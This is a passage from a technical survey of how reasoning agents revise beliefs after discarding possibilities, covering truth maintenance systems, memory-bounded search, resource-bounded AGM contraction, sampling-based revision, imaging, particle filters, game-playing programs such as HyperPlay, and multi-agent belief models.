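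An agent using the ATMS needs no trigger for retrieval, because every consistent set of assumptions stays available. It is closer to an agent that tracks every possibility in compact form than to one that discards some, and its labels can grow as fast as the number of worlds they replace. If a conclusion depends on twenty facts, each of which follows from either of two assumptions, its label has to list 2²⁰ (1,048,576) sets of assumptions. De Kleer recommends the ATMS for tasks in which the agent must explore a good share of the possible solutions, and says that controlling it takes extra work when the agent is looking for only a few. An agent that discards possibilities to save effort is usually looking for one good explanation, so Doyle's system suits it better.

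The labels don't record plausibility either. After the card fails, the shopper can tell from her records that M and R cannot both be true, but not which one she should give up. She still needs a ranking to decide between a broken reader and an empty account.

### A number for each deleted branch

An agent can store much less than its reason for discarding a possibility and still know when to reconsider it. The idea comes from programs that search for the lowest-cost route to a goal. The standard method, A*, explores a tree of partial routes and gives each a value f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate, never too high, of the remaining cost. It always extends the route with the lowest f and keeps every route it has generated. Russell says in *Efficient memory-bounded search methods* that storing all these routes for a sliding-tile puzzle could fill the memory of a 64-megabyte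 workstation in under ten minutes.

When its memory is full, Russell's algorithm SMA* deletes the route end point with the highest f. The point before it stores the lowest value found among its successors. This value indicates how promising it would be to continue from that point, but not which way to go. The program regenerates the deleted branch if every other option comes to look worse than the stored value.

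The agent permanently loses some detail. In Russell's example, the program had calculated a value of 6 for a point before deleting it. The number stored in the point's ancestor is 5, so if the program regenerates the branch, it can give the point a value of only 5 until it explores further. Zhou and Hansen (2002), in "Memory-Bounded A* Graph Search", found that when several routes lead to the same place, the stored numbers can be inconsistent, so the program may later find a better route to a place it had already dealt with.

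SMA* can still save a lot of memory. On small sliding-tile puzzles, it explored no more than A* did as long as it had over 32% of the memory that A* needed. With less memory, it had to regenerate more branches, and Russell's data suggest that halving the memory multiplied the number of steps by about 2.5. SMA* still finds the optimal route as long as its memory can hold every point on that route. *Enhanced Simplified Memory-bounded A Star (SMA*+)* (Lovinger and Zhang, 2017) describes it as still the leading method of its kind 25 years later.

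Russell's subject is routes, but an agent that ranks its worlds could store the same thing to guard against the silent error. The bicycle's owner gave "gone" a rank of 3 and "at the rack" a rank of 0, and added 1 to "at the rack" for each report that the bicycle had gone. Suppose she deletes the "gone" worlds and stores only the number 3. Observations never reduce a world's rank, so the deleted worlds cannot rank below 3. While the rank of "at the rack" is 3 or less, no deleted world is more plausible than the one she kept. The fourth report raises that rank to 4, so she knows to regenerate the deleted worlds.

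This alarm resembles the probability limit for a discarding agent, but a run of unsurprising reports does not set it off, because each has rank 0 and adds nothing to her total. It can still go off needlessly. Four astonishing phone calls about the colour of the rack would also raise her total to 4, although they are just as astonishing if the bicycle has gone. She would then regenerate the deleted worlds, find that their totals had risen to 7, and return to her earlier beliefs. She needs a record of the calls to work out those totals, so she can use the stored number to decide when to consult her history, but she still has to keep that history.

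### Sentences instead of worlds

The bicycle's owner may have thousands of beliefs, and she doesn't go through them all when she finds the rack empty. Wassermann (1998), in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, formalizes this by giving beliefs a status. An agent may represent a belief explicitly, or the belief may merely follow from others. An explicit belief may be active, meaning in use at the moment, or inactive in memory. The agent may fully accept a belief or hold it only provisionally, as the shopper might hold her belief that the card reader is broken. Wassermann treats thinking and remembering as operations that change a belief's status.

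Wassermann's doctoral thesis of the same title (2000) adds an efficient method for finding which of an agent's beliefs are relevant to new information. The agent revises those beliefs by the usual methods and leaves the rest alone. In one of her examples, a person photocopies an article and gets blank pages. He has to question whether he placed the article correctly and whether the machine works, but not his belief that it always rains in Amsterdam.

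An idle belief stays in memory but isn't used in reasoning, and the agent can make it active again whenever it becomes relevant. The agent doesn't permanently lose any explicit belief, but it can overlook a relevant one. If the owner once agreed to lend her bicycle to her sister, and the empty rack doesn't remind her of this, she will choose between the thief and the caretaker even though she has a better explanation in memory.

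*Approximate belief revision* (Chopra, Parikh and Wassermann, 2001) describes a method for giving up a belief while considering only a chosen set of relevant basic facts, and makes explicit how much computation this takes. *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, by Alechina, Jago and Logan, reports that the method's running time grows as O(|K| · |A| · 2ˢ), where |K| is the size of the agent's stored beliefs, |A| is the size of the sentence it gives up and s is the number of relevant facts. Counting more facts as relevant brings the result closer to the one the full AGM theory would give, but each extra fact doubles the time. With ten relevant facts, 2ˢ is 1,024, and with twenty it is over a million. Adding to the agent's other stored beliefs increases the time much less, because the time grows only in proportion to their size.

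### A fast agent with simple beliefs

Doyle argued that a practical agent must give up the AGM requirements that its beliefs be consistent and include all their logical consequences. Alechina and colleagues keep both requirements but weaken the logic, so that the agent has few consequences to draw. Its beliefs are "literals", which are basic facts or their negations, such as "the account has money" or "the reader does not work". It can reason only by applying a fixed program of rules, each of which derives one literal from others.

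For each literal, the agent stores the reasons for believing it and the conclusions it supports. To give up a literal A, which logicians call contraction, the agent follows three steps:

1. It deletes every recorded reason in which A is a premise.
2. For each reason that supports A, it gives up the weakest premise in the same way. If A was an observation or a starting belief, it has no premises, and the agent just deletes the record.
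3. It deletes A.

Without step 2, the agent's rules would immediately derive A again. The agent handles each recorded reason only a few times, so the procedure takes time O(kr + n), where r is the number of rules, k is the largest number of premises in a rule and n is the number of literals in memory. With 1,000 rules of up to three premises each and 500 literals, that is at most about 5,000 steps.

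The agent ranks its beliefs to find the weakest premise. A reason is as strong as its weakest premise, and a belief is as strong as the strongest reason for it. The ranking takes little extra time and guarantees that the agent never gives up anything stronger than A. The agent may still give up more than it has to. If A follows from B and C together and also from B and D together, giving up B alone would be enough, but the agent will give up C and D if they are both weaker than B.

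The procedure satisfies all the basic AGM postulates for contraction except Recovery, which requires that an agent that gives up a belief and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs. Suppose the agent believes A, and a rule derives B from A. To give up B, it must also give up A. If it later learns that B is true, it gets B back but not A, since no rule derives A from B. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the agent could save a copy of its memory before each contraction and restore the copy if its next step is to add the same belief back.

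### Why revision fails the Success postulate

Revision adds a belief and keeps the whole set consistent. The agent adds the new literal and applies its rules until they yield nothing more. If it finds both a literal and its negation in memory, it gives up the weaker one, and repeats this until no such pair is left. Alechina and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies all six basic AGM postulates for revision except Success, which requires the agent to believe the new information afterwards.

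Suppose the bicycle's owner has just seen her bicycle at the rack, and a neighbour tells her that a thief has taken it. She adds "a thief has taken it", and one of her rules derives "it is not at the rack", which contradicts what she saw. She gives up the derived belief because it is only as strong as the neighbour's word. Step 2 of contraction then requires her to give up its only premise, the news about the thief, which leaves her with the beliefs she had before.

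This seems a sensible way to treat a neighbour who is probably mistaken, and Success was already the most doubtful of the postulates. Alechina and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure an agent satisfies Success. The agent must rank new information above everything else in memory, for example by always preferring the most recent information, and the rules alone must not derive a contradiction from any single literal. But an agent that always prefers the most recent information would believe every false reading from a faulty sensor.

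The bigger worry for a discarding agent is what contraction deletes. The shopper might have three rules: if the card fails and the account has money, the reader doesn't work; if the card fails and the reader works, the account is empty; and if the machine gives no cash, the account is empty. The table compares the results with those for the other things an agent could store, assuming she is more confident that the account has money than that the reader works.

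| Method | After the card fails | After the machine gives no cash |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen's replay | Money in the account, reader broken | Account empty, reader works |
| Doyle's system, with the reader as culprit | Money in the account, reader broken | Account empty, reader works |
| De Kleer's ATMS | Money in the account or a working reader, but not both | Account empty, reader may be assumed to work |
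| Contraction by Alechina and colleagues | Money in the account, reader broken | Account empty, reader broken |
| The same, also deleting beliefs that have lost all their reasons | Money in the account, reader broken | Account empty, no view on the reader |

In the fourth row, the shopper still believes that the reader is broken after losing her only reason to think so. Alechina and colleagues also describe the stricter version in the last row, whose running time is of the same order. It removes the baseless belief but doesn't restore her original belief that the reader works, because she deleted that belief when the card failed and no rule derives it. Doyle's system can reinstate the belief because it keeps the sentence and its reason on record while the sentence is not believed. The extra memory use seems worthwhile for an agent that expects to be wrong sometimes.

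### Does storing sentences avoid the problem?

A few sentences can describe more worlds than any computer could list, so an agent that stores sentences needs less memory than one that lists worlds. But it needs more inference, because it has to reason from its sentences to find out which worlds they allow. Alechina and colleagues note that in ordinary logic, revising a stored list of sentences is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, because the agent must keep checking whether the list is consistent. An agent that cannot finish the inference is not much better off than one that has discarded the worlds.

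Alechina and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting what the agent can infer and store. Their agent cannot reason by cases. If it has one rule that the owner will walk home if a thief took her bicycle, and another that she will walk home if the caretaker moved it, it cannot combine them to conclude that she will walk home either way. It cannot even store the belief that one of the two happened, because that belief is not a literal. It can only believe that a thief took the bicycle, believe that the caretaker moved it, or have no view. An agent needs to keep a short list of alternatives open after a surprise, so for this purpose the weaker logic also discards possibilities, but it does so when the designer chooses the language, before the agent has observed anything.

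An agent short of time may also have to act before it has applied all its rules. Alechina and colleagues prove that such an agent still counts as a perfect reasoner in their weak logic if its beliefs include only the rules it has applied so far. This standard is generous, because an agent can meet it while missing a conflict in what it has been told. Suppose the owner believes that her bicycle is at the rack and has just heard that a man cut the lock, but has not yet applied the rule that connects cut locks with missing bicycles. Her beliefs do not contain both a literal and its negation, so she detects no contradiction and still plans to cycle home. An agent that stores worlds can detect an empty model with very little computation, while an agent that stores sentences may have to do a lot of reasoning to discover that it has made a mistake.

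So storing sentences mostly moves the problem from memory to inference. This can still be worthwhile, because the agent can postpone inference and often never has to do it. The owner can keep a sentence about thieves for years without thinking about it, and if nobody steals her bicycle, she never has to reason from it. Storing sentences is less worthwhile when the agent has to act soon after a surprise. L2 had everything it needed to explain the fourth flow fault in the Martian plant, but it still took 207 seconds. A spacecraft in the middle of an engine burn may not be able to wait that long, even if a fuel plant can.

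## What if the agent generates new possibilities instead of retrieving the old ones?

L2 took so long on the fourth flow fault because it had to find changes that resolved every conflict on record. Often an agent only needs to generate a few possibilities that fit what it has observed, without checking whether it once discarded them. Some bridge programs work this way. They deal the unseen cards at random many times, keep only the deals that fit the play so far, and use those deals to choose their next card.

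### Believing what all the samples share

Thielscher (2016), in *Sampling-Based Belief Revision*, works out what this method does to an agent's beliefs. The agent holds a fixed number n of possible worlds, called its sample, and believes whatever is true in all of them. When it observes φ, it keeps the sampled worlds that fit φ and replaces each of the others with a new world that fits. The new worlds may come from a random process, but Thielscher assumes that their order is fixed in advance. They wait in a line, and the agent takes the next ones that fit. If S is the old sample, the new one is

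S / φ = (S ∩ Mods(φ)) ∪ minₖ(Mods(φ))

where k is the number of replacements the agent needs and minₖ picks the first k worlds in the line that fit φ and are not already in the sample. If too few worlds fit, the sample shrinks.

In his example, six cards are unaccounted for (♣2, ♠2, ♣3, ♥3, ♦3 and ♦4), and another player holds two of them. That allows fifteen hands, and the line begins:

1. ♣3 ♦3
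2. ♣2 ♥3
3. ♥3 ♦4
4. ♠2 ♦4
5. ♠2 ♥3
6. ♦3 ♦4

An agent with a sample of two starts with hands 1 and 2. Both contain a club, so it believes that the player has a club. Someone then leads a heart and the player does not follow suit, which means she has no hearts. Hand 1 has no hearts, so the agent keeps it. Hands 2 and 3 both contain hearts, so the agent replaces hand 2 with hand 4. Hand 4 has no club, so the agent stops believing that the player has one.

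This violates Vacuity, the AGM postulate that an agent that learns something compatible with its beliefs gives up none of those beliefs. "No hearts" was compatible with the agent's beliefs, because hand 1 has no heart, yet the agent lost its belief that there was a club.

Subexpansion fails for a similar reason. After learning "no hearts", the agent has hands 1 and 4. If we add the belief that the player holds ♦3, it follows that she also holds ♣3, because only hand 1 contains ♦3. Subexpansion therefore requires an agent that learns "no hearts, and she holds ♦3" together to believe that she holds ♣3. The sampling agent keeps hand 1, skips hand 4 because it lacks ♦3, and takes hand 6. Hand 6 doesn't contain ♣3, so the agent has no view on whether she holds that card.

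If all fifteen hands are equally likely, the agent dropped its belief that the player has a club just as that belief became more probable. Nine of the fifteen hands contain a club, which is 60%, but seven of the ten hands without a heart do, which is 70%. The agent also came to believe that the player has a diamond, because hands 1 and 4 both contain one, although a diamond was exactly as probable as a club both before and after the observation. The agent held both beliefs only because of which hands happened to come first in the line. Such chance beliefs are rarer with a larger sample. Two different hands drawn at random both contain a club about 34% of the time, while five different hands all contain one about 4% of the time.

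But obeying Vacuity would have been worse, because the agent would have had to keep only hand 1 and believe that the player held exactly ♣3 and ♦3, when nine other hands were just as likely.

### Replacing worlds before the model is empty

If Andersen's agent had kept hands 1 and 2, it would remove hand 2 and carry on with hand 1, because it never revisits discarded worlds while a kept one survives. It therefore satisfies Vacuity when an observation only gives it information about a fixed situation, but it also grows more opinionated as it runs out of worlds. Here it would be certain of a hand that has one chance in ten, and nothing in its model would indicate a problem until an observation contradicted that hand too.

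A sampling agent reconsiders sooner, but it can still make the silent error because it replaces a world only when an observation contradicts that world. The friend's phone call about the missing bicycle would not make the owner replace any worlds.

The sampling agent also needs a record of its observations. Suppose that after observing "no hearts" it learns that the player holds ♠2. It discards hand 1 and keeps hand 4. The next hand in line that contains ♠2 is hand 5, but that hand includes a heart, and the agent has already seen that the player has none. Sampling spares the agent the search through restriction sequences, but it still has to check each new world against everything it has observed. Thielscher's results cover a single revision, and he leaves repeated revision for later work.

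### Six postulates and a family of orders

Thielscher proves that a sampling agent satisfies the other six AGM postulates, whatever order the worlds come in. It satisfies Success because every world in the new sample fits the observation, and Consistency because it finds a fitting world if there is one. It satisfies Inclusion because it never drops a world that fits. The agent may lose old beliefs, but it never adopts one that doesn't follow from its old beliefs together with the observation. For example, its new belief in a diamond followed from them because hand 1, the only sampled hand without a heart, contains a diamond. If the observation fits no world in the sample, Inclusion doesn't restrict what the agent can come to believe, because its old beliefs and the observation contradict each other and every sentence follows from a contradiction.

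An agent that satisfies all eight postulates behaves as if it had one plausibility order and always chose the most plausible worlds that fit. A sampling agent behaves as if it had several orders and combined the choices that each of them makes:

Mods(K * φ) = min(Mods(φ), ≤₁) ∪ … ∪ min(Mods(φ), ≤ₘ)

The worlds the agent believes possible must be exactly the worlds that are most plausible in at least one of the orders. In the card example, one order is the line itself, and another is the line with hand 1 moved to the end. After "no hearts", the first order selects hand 1 and the second selects hand 4, and these two hands are the agent's new sample. Fifteen orders, each with a different hand moved to the end, reproduce every revision this agent could make.

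Thielscher claims that any such family of orders gives a method that satisfies the six postulates, and that any method that satisfies them comes from such a family. He proves the first claim but only sketches a proof of the second, and the second claim is false as stated. Suppose an agent believes in one world, learns that it is false, and has three others to choose from, a, b and c. If all three fit the new information, it settles on a. If only a and b fit, it leaves both open, and it does the same with b and c. If only a and c fit, it settles on a. These choices are consistent with the six postulates, but no family of orders can produce them. If a family selects only a from all three, then every order in it ranks a above b, so none of them can select b when only a and b fit.

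The second claim needs a further condition, Cautious Monotony. If an agent would believe ψ after learning φ, then after learning φ and ψ together it must hold every belief it would have held after learning φ alone. Sampling agents meet this condition because, if all the worlds they would select for φ also fit ψ, they select the same worlds for φ and ψ together. A family of orders therefore correctly describes sampling agents, though not every method that satisfies the six postulates.

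### Moving belief to the nearest world

Thielscher also gives an everyday reason to use more than one order. When John eats out, he has either Asian food in Thai Town without dessert or Western food elsewhere with dessert. The one exception is a favourite Asian restaurant outside Thai Town, where he has dessert. John says he ate out last night and had dessert. Under Vacuity, we must conclude that he ate Western food. If we instead treat the two cuisines as separate hypotheses and revise each one, the Western hypothesis stays the same and the Asian one becomes a meal at the exceptional restaurant. We then believe that he ate outside Thai Town but have no view on the cuisine.

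In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way of revising probabilities, called imaging, that treats every possible world like this. A world that fits the evidence keeps its probability. A world that doesn't fit passes its probability to the nearest world that does. If B(v) is the old probability of world v, the new probability of a world w in which φ is true is

B_φ(w) = the sum of B(v) over every world v whose nearest φ-world is w

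When evidence rules out a world, imaging moves that world's probability to nearby worlds consistent with the evidence. Unlike Bayes' rule, it therefore still gives an answer when the evidence contradicts everything the agent believed. An agent that has deleted every world except the one it thought most likely can work out which worlds are near that one and move its belief to them.

*Probabilistic Belief Revision via Similarity of Worlds*, by Rens, Meyer and colleagues, gives the example of Quinton, who is sure that Keaton has a quail and a raven and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Keaton also has a swallow. Keaton's sister then says that Keaton has no quails. Quinton can measure the distance between two worlds by counting the facts they differ on. Under imaging, he removes the quail and changes nothing else, so he is still sure that Keaton has a raven.

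Lewis assumed that each world has a single nearest world that fits. Later versions divide the probability equally when several are equally near. Rens and colleagues also consider a method that gives some probability to every world that fits, with nearer worlds getting more. With this method, Quinton's confidence in the raven falls to 0.73. The news wasn't about ravens, so whether his confidence should fall depends on why he was wrong about the quail. He has little reason to doubt the raven if he mistook one bird for another, but good reason if he was thinking of somebody else's birds. Neither measure of distance represents the reason for his mistake.

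This second method also moves probability away from worlds that already fit the evidence. Rens and colleagues therefore propose an agent that uses Bayes' rule when the evidence is compatible with its beliefs and turns to similarity only when it isn't.

Imaging replaces the lost plausibility order with a measure of resemblance, so it assumes that the truth is probably close to what the agent believed. Suppose a bicycle's owner believed in w₁, in which the bicycle is at the rack and no thief has taken it. World w₂, in which somebody other than a thief has moved it, differs from w₁ in one fact, and world w₃, in which a thief has taken it, differs in two. On seeing the empty rack, she would give all her belief to w₂, even if thieves took a bicycle from her street every night. Suppose her designer also records whether the caretaker has moved the bicycle, and assumes that only he or a thief could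 have. Both explanations then differ from w₁ in two facts, so this change in the designer's vocabulary leads her to divide her belief equally between them.

Rens and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They point out that a man can be similar to a lion in bravery but not in diet, and propose that similarity should depend on the evidence. The 2016 paper *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* instead adjusts the result of imaging by how probable the observation is in each world, which restores some of the information that similarity leaves out.

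Imaging can also give different results depending on whether pieces of evidence are applied separately or together. At the records fair, the shopper starts out believing r₁, in which her account has money and the card reader works. After her card fails, an empty account and a broken reader are equally near to r₁, so each gets a probability of 0.5. When the cash machine gives her nothing, the 0.5 for "money, broken reader" moves to "no money, broken reader". She now thinks there is an even chance that the reader is broken, although the empty account explains both failures. If she had kept her starting belief and applied both pieces of evidence to it at once, she would have concluded that the account was empty and the reader worked. Hunter and Delgrande's reason for revising starting beliefs instead of present ones also applies here.

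### How a sample loses the truth by accident

Most sampling programs draw their possible worlds at random. For example, a robot's particles are randomly sampled guesses about its position, and they can all miss the true position even if nobody picks the robot up and moves it. If the true position has a probability of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 random particles will be there. With 100 particles, the chance is 0.6%.

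Particles can also disappear from a place they once covered. Suppose a robot cannot tell two identical corridors apart and has half its particles in each. Whenever it draws a new collection, one corridor may gain a few particles by chance, and the next draw starts from the new numbers. If the robot draws each particle independently, one corridor will eventually lose all of them, even though no sensor reading counted against it. *Transformer-based Monte Carlo Localization in Construction Meshes* (2026) calls the result mode collapse. Its filter selects particles at regular intervals instead of independently, which helps unlikely ones survive. It also adds guesses from a program that recognises places.

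A very informative observation can be just as damaging. A particle filter usually predicts where each particle will go next, then compares the prediction with the observation. If the observation is precise, almost every prediction is far from it, and the new collection consists of copies of the one or two that came closest. In *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) move the particles from the prediction towards the observation in several small steps, and report significantly better planning as a result.

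Andersen's agent discards a world because it ranks that world low. A particle filter can lose a world even when it assigns that world as high a probability as any other, so a designer cannot prevent the loss just by making the agent better at estimating plausibility.

### Altering the guesses that remain

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, use particles for planning. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. Their program, POMCP, holds K particles, each a complete guess at the state. After a real action and a real observation, it does the following:

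1. It picks a particle at random and simulates the action from it.
2. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it keeps the resulting state as a new particle. Otherwise, it throws the result away.
3. It repeats this until it has K new particles.

If one simulation in a hundred matches the real observation, the program needs about 100,000 simulations to collect 1,000 particles. If no particle can produce that observation, the program will never collect any, and the model will be empty, as before.

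Silver and Veness reduce this danger by "reinvigorating" the particles, which means altering some of them to make new ones. In Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid, which has about 10¹⁸ states, POMCP swaps two ships of different sizes, puts two smaller ships in the place of a larger one, or moves up to four ships to random positions. It keeps the new arrangement if it is legal. In a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and about 10⁵⁶ states, it moves one or two ghosts to random places. It adds one such particle for every sixteen simulations it runs while planning a move.

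Much like imaging, these alterations assume that the truth resembles something the agent already believes possible. They also take little compute because they check little. A new Pac-Man particle has to fit only the latest observation, so it may contradict an earlier one, as may the imposters that L2 can admit after deleting old evidence.

In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships over 50 moves sooner, on average, than random play did. In Pac-Man, without any hints about good moves, it averaged 260 points, while a simpler planner that ran simulations but built no search tree averaged 130. Silver and Veness say that reinvigoration is particularly important in Battleship, but they don't compare runs with and without it, so the scores don't show how much it contributed.

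### Repairing a guess along its own history

HyperPlay checks its new guesses much more thoroughly. Schofield, Cerexhe and Thielscher introduced it in *HyperPlay* (2012) for general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. When the rules hide some moves, HyperPlay keeps a set of models, each a complete history of the game with guesses for the hidden moves.

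In *General Game Playing with Imperfect Information*, Schofield and Thielscher (2019) describe how HyperPlay responds when an observation contradicts one of these models. It marks the last guessed move as bad and tries another. If every alternative fails, it goes back one round, marks that round's guess as bad too, and tries again. It remembers the bad moves, so it never tries the same failed sequence twice. Unlike Andersen's agent, HyperPlay repairs each model as soon as it fails. Schofield and Thielscher sketch a proof that every model HyperPlay accepts fits all its observations, and that it can reach every history that fits them.

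One test of HyperPlay used Blind Breakthrough, a relative of chess in which each player has two rows of pawns and cannot see the opponent's. A game on a full 8 × 8 board could have up to 6 × 10²³ possible histories by round 32, and a history filled in at random had less than a 0.01% chance of being valid. HyperPlay was still using half its models at that point, having set the others aside because repairing them was taking too long. For the same amount of work, it produced about 48 times as many valid histories as random guessing.

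This efficiency can skew the sample of models. HyperPlay goes back no further than it must, so a repaired model tends to resemble the one it replaces. If only a few histories survive from a particular opening, all the models that began with that opening end up on those few histories. In the middle of a game of noughts and crosses with hidden marks, the models were typically spread so unevenly that uniform sampling would produce such a result only about one time in a thousand.

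The crowding seems to do little harm to the program's play. Schofield and Thielscher compare two corrections in *General Game Playing with Imperfect-Information Appendix*, one that gives duplicate models less weight and one that replaces them. Across eight games, the largest improvement was from 82.0 to 85.3 points, in a version of Battleship, and every other change was smaller than the margin of error. The amount of information seems to matter more. Against an opponent that could see the true state of the game, HyperPlay was competitive at Blind Breakthrough once it had enough models. It did much worse at the hidden noughts and crosses, where it received few observations and often lost before it could form an accurate picture of the board.

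Histories that fit the same observations may not be equally likely. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The host had two doors to choose from if the car is behind the contestant's door, but only one if it is behind the other closed door. HyperPlay divides the weight of each history by the number of choices at every step, which gives the contestant's door a probability of 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3. Counting both histories equally would give each door a probability of 1/2, so switching would appear to make no difference.

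Even when the program keeps several models, it still treats each one as fact. Schofield and Thielscher describe a game in which the program must cut the right one of two wires to disarm a bomb. Success is worth 100 points, and the program can ask which wire to cut for 10 points. The answer is red in half its models and blue in the other half, but within each model the program already has the answer, so asking appears to waste 10 points. It never asks, and it guesses right half the time, for an average of 50 points instead of a certain 90. A later version, HyperPlay-II, simulates players who don't know the hidden moves, so it can account for the value of asking. It also needs far more computation, because it replays the game from the start for every model.

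### Starting again from the evidence

An agent that can generate possibilities with little enough computation doesn't need to rely on its old ones. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) give a robot a map and sixteen distance readings. Their program begins with a box that contains every possible position and heading. It splits the box into eight, deletes any part in which too few of the readings could have occurred, and repeats this until the remaining boxes are very small. It requires only 70% or 80% of the readings to fit, since people and furniture may block the rest. It then uses the robot's record of its movements to choose between the remaining positions.

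Bilevich and colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory, an apartment and a large indoor space. They report that it can find a kidnapped robot in real time, although places that look the same to the sensors all remain candidates. They also prove that one of the candidates is always close to the true position, as long as the program has correctly learned how the surroundings tend to change. The method can search every possibility because a robot on a flat floor has only three unknowns, two for its position and one for its heading. A spacecraft like the one Livingstone monitored has far too many states to search this way.

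A particle filter that rejects suspect readings can also fail to generate new guesses when it most needs them. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) describes a small drone with four distance sensors. Its program combines a filter for suspect readings, like the tour guide Rhino's, with the random particles of augmented Monte Carlo localisation. In simulations, its position estimate was off by about 5 centimetres on average, while an ordinary particle filter's was off by 12.3 centimetres when there were moving obstacles. But if the drone is badly lost, it may reject all four readings. With no readings to judge its particles by, it adds no random ones and stays lost for longer. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar say this happened rarely, and suggest that after several such rejections in a row the drone should temporarily accept every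 reading within range.

Some recent planners use a language model to generate new possibilities. In *Tru-POMDP* (2025), each particle is a guess about the state of the surroundings and about where objects should go. The planner removes the particles that an observation contradicts and adds up the weight of those that remain. If the total is below a threshold, such as 0.3, a language model generates new particles, which receive all the lost weight. The planner therefore acts later than Thielscher's agent, which replaces every contradicted world, but earlier than Andersen's, which waits until its model is empty. A language model might also generate a possibility that no designer wrote into the starting model, such as a pickpocket at a records fair. Unlike HyperPlay's search, though, it has not been proven able to reach every possibility that fits the observations.

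The threshold can also give new guesses too much weight. Suppose the planner thinks a cup is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, opens one and finds the cup there. Three-quarters of the weight disappears, so the language model's suggestions receive a combined weight of 0.75. The particles that put the cup in the right drawer now count for only a quarter of the total, even though nothing surprising has happened.

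## What changes when agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs?

A possibility that one agent has ruled out can still matter if another agent believes it. A household robot that finds a cup in the second of four drawers can forget the other three. But if the cup's owner still thinks it is in the first drawer, the robot needs that possibility in its model to predict where she will look.

Andersen wants planning agents to anticipate each other in this way. He suggests extending the record shop example by giving the seller the goal that the shopper has the records if she has paid. The shopper predicts what the seller will do by imagining herself in his place and planning for his goal. Until she pays, his goal is already met, so he does nothing. Once she pays, he can meet it only by handing over the records. Her predictions will be wrong if her model misrepresents what he believes.

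### Deleting a world that somebody else believes

Suppose the shopper believes that the card reader works, the seller believes that it is broken, and each knows what the other thinks. Two worlds are enough to model this, w₁, where the card reader works, and w₂, where it is broken. The shopper ranks w₁ first and the seller ranks w₂ first. Because the shopper knows what the seller thinks, she can predict that he will refuse her card and send her to the cash machine.

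If she keeps only the world she finds most plausible, she deletes w₂. The seller's most plausible remaining world is then w₁, so in her model he now believes the reader works, and she expects him to take her card. She has replaced a correct belief about him with a false one.

When the seller refuses the card, she may end up with the empty model, even if she was right about the reader. An agent can therefore discard a false possibility and still be unable to explain what happens next.

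### Restricting a model for a group

Andersen's solution is to keep every world that somebody in a chosen group believes possible. For an agent i and a world x, write Minᵢᵏ(x) for the k + 1 most plausible levels among the worlds that i compares with x. For a group G and a set of worlds X, the agent keeps

Bᵏ(X) = ⋃ Minᵢᵏ(x), taken over every x in X and every i in G

The agent first applies this operation to the worlds it thinks might be actual, which gives the depth-0 restriction. Applying it again to the result gives depth 1, and so on. Depth 0 keeps the worlds needed for what each agent believes, and depth 1 adds those needed for what each agent believes about the others' beliefs. If the designer sets no depth, the agent repeats the operation until it adds no new worlds.

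Andersen illustrates the definition with two states, S₁ and S₂, each containing two worlds and two agents. In S₁ both agents rank w₁ first, so degree 0 keeps only w₁ and degree 1 keeps both worlds. In S₂ the agents rank the worlds in opposite orders, like the shopper and the seller, so both worlds remain even at degree 0. Which worlds remain also depends on the group. If the shopper restricted S₂ for herself alone, she would still delete w₂.

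The printed definition leaves out the degree when it repeats the operation, so every step after the first would use degree 0. Then w₂ would disappear from S₁ at degree 1, but Andersen's example keeps it, so the omission is probably a mistake.

Suppose the shopper is certain that the card reader works. The seller believes it is broken, and he also thinks she believes he switched it off to make customers pay cash. Representing this requires a third world, w₃, in which he did switch it off. At depth 0, she keeps w₁, which she believes, and w₂, which he believes, but deletes w₃. In her model, the seller then thinks she agrees that the reader is broken. At depth 1, she also keeps w₃ and can foresee that he will want to defend himself.

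The number of worlds kept can grow quickly with depth. If only one world might be actual, and each of five agents finds only one world most plausible from any given world, the restriction can keep 5 worlds at depth 0, 21 at depth 1 and 85 at depth 2. With one agent, it would keep only one world.

Keeping the worlds that other agents believe possible can, as a side effect, leave an agent with an alternative when her own beliefs fail. In the single-agent version of the record shop, the shopper at degree 0 had no world left after her card failed. In S₂ she still has w₂, because the seller believed it. She cannot count on such disagreement, since a group may agree on something false.

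The same side effect limits how much Andersen's restriction simplifies planning. Because w₂ stays in the shopper's model, a failed payment stays in her planning tree, even though she doesn't expect one. The restriction does not distinguish worlds she thinks she may be in from worlds she needs only for modeling the seller. Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, call the first kind "actually possible" and the second "virtually possible", and separate them sharply for any agent that repairs its beliefs. A planner that made this distinction could keep w₂ to predict the seller without planning for a broken reader.

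### How one agent can run out of worlds

Many multi-agent systems use Kripke models, which represent each agent's beliefs with links between worlds rather than a plausibility order. An agent's links go from each world to the worlds it would consider possible if that world were actual. In a given world, the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds its links reach from there. If its links from that world reach no worlds, it believes everything, just as an agent with the empty model does.

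Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show how easily an agent can end up with contradictory beliefs. Alice believes that she locked her office door. The model has two worlds, one where the door is locked and one where it is open, and Alice's links from both lead only to the locked one. Bob tells her that the door was open, and the update removes the locked world. Only the open world remains, and Alice has no link to it, so she now believes both that the door is open and that it isn't.

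The standard product update cannot add the link she is missing. Like Andersen's version, it pairs worlds with events, and an agent has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) only if it already had a link from w to v and has one from e to f. An update can therefore copy or remove an agent's links, but it cannot add a link to a world the agent had already excluded.

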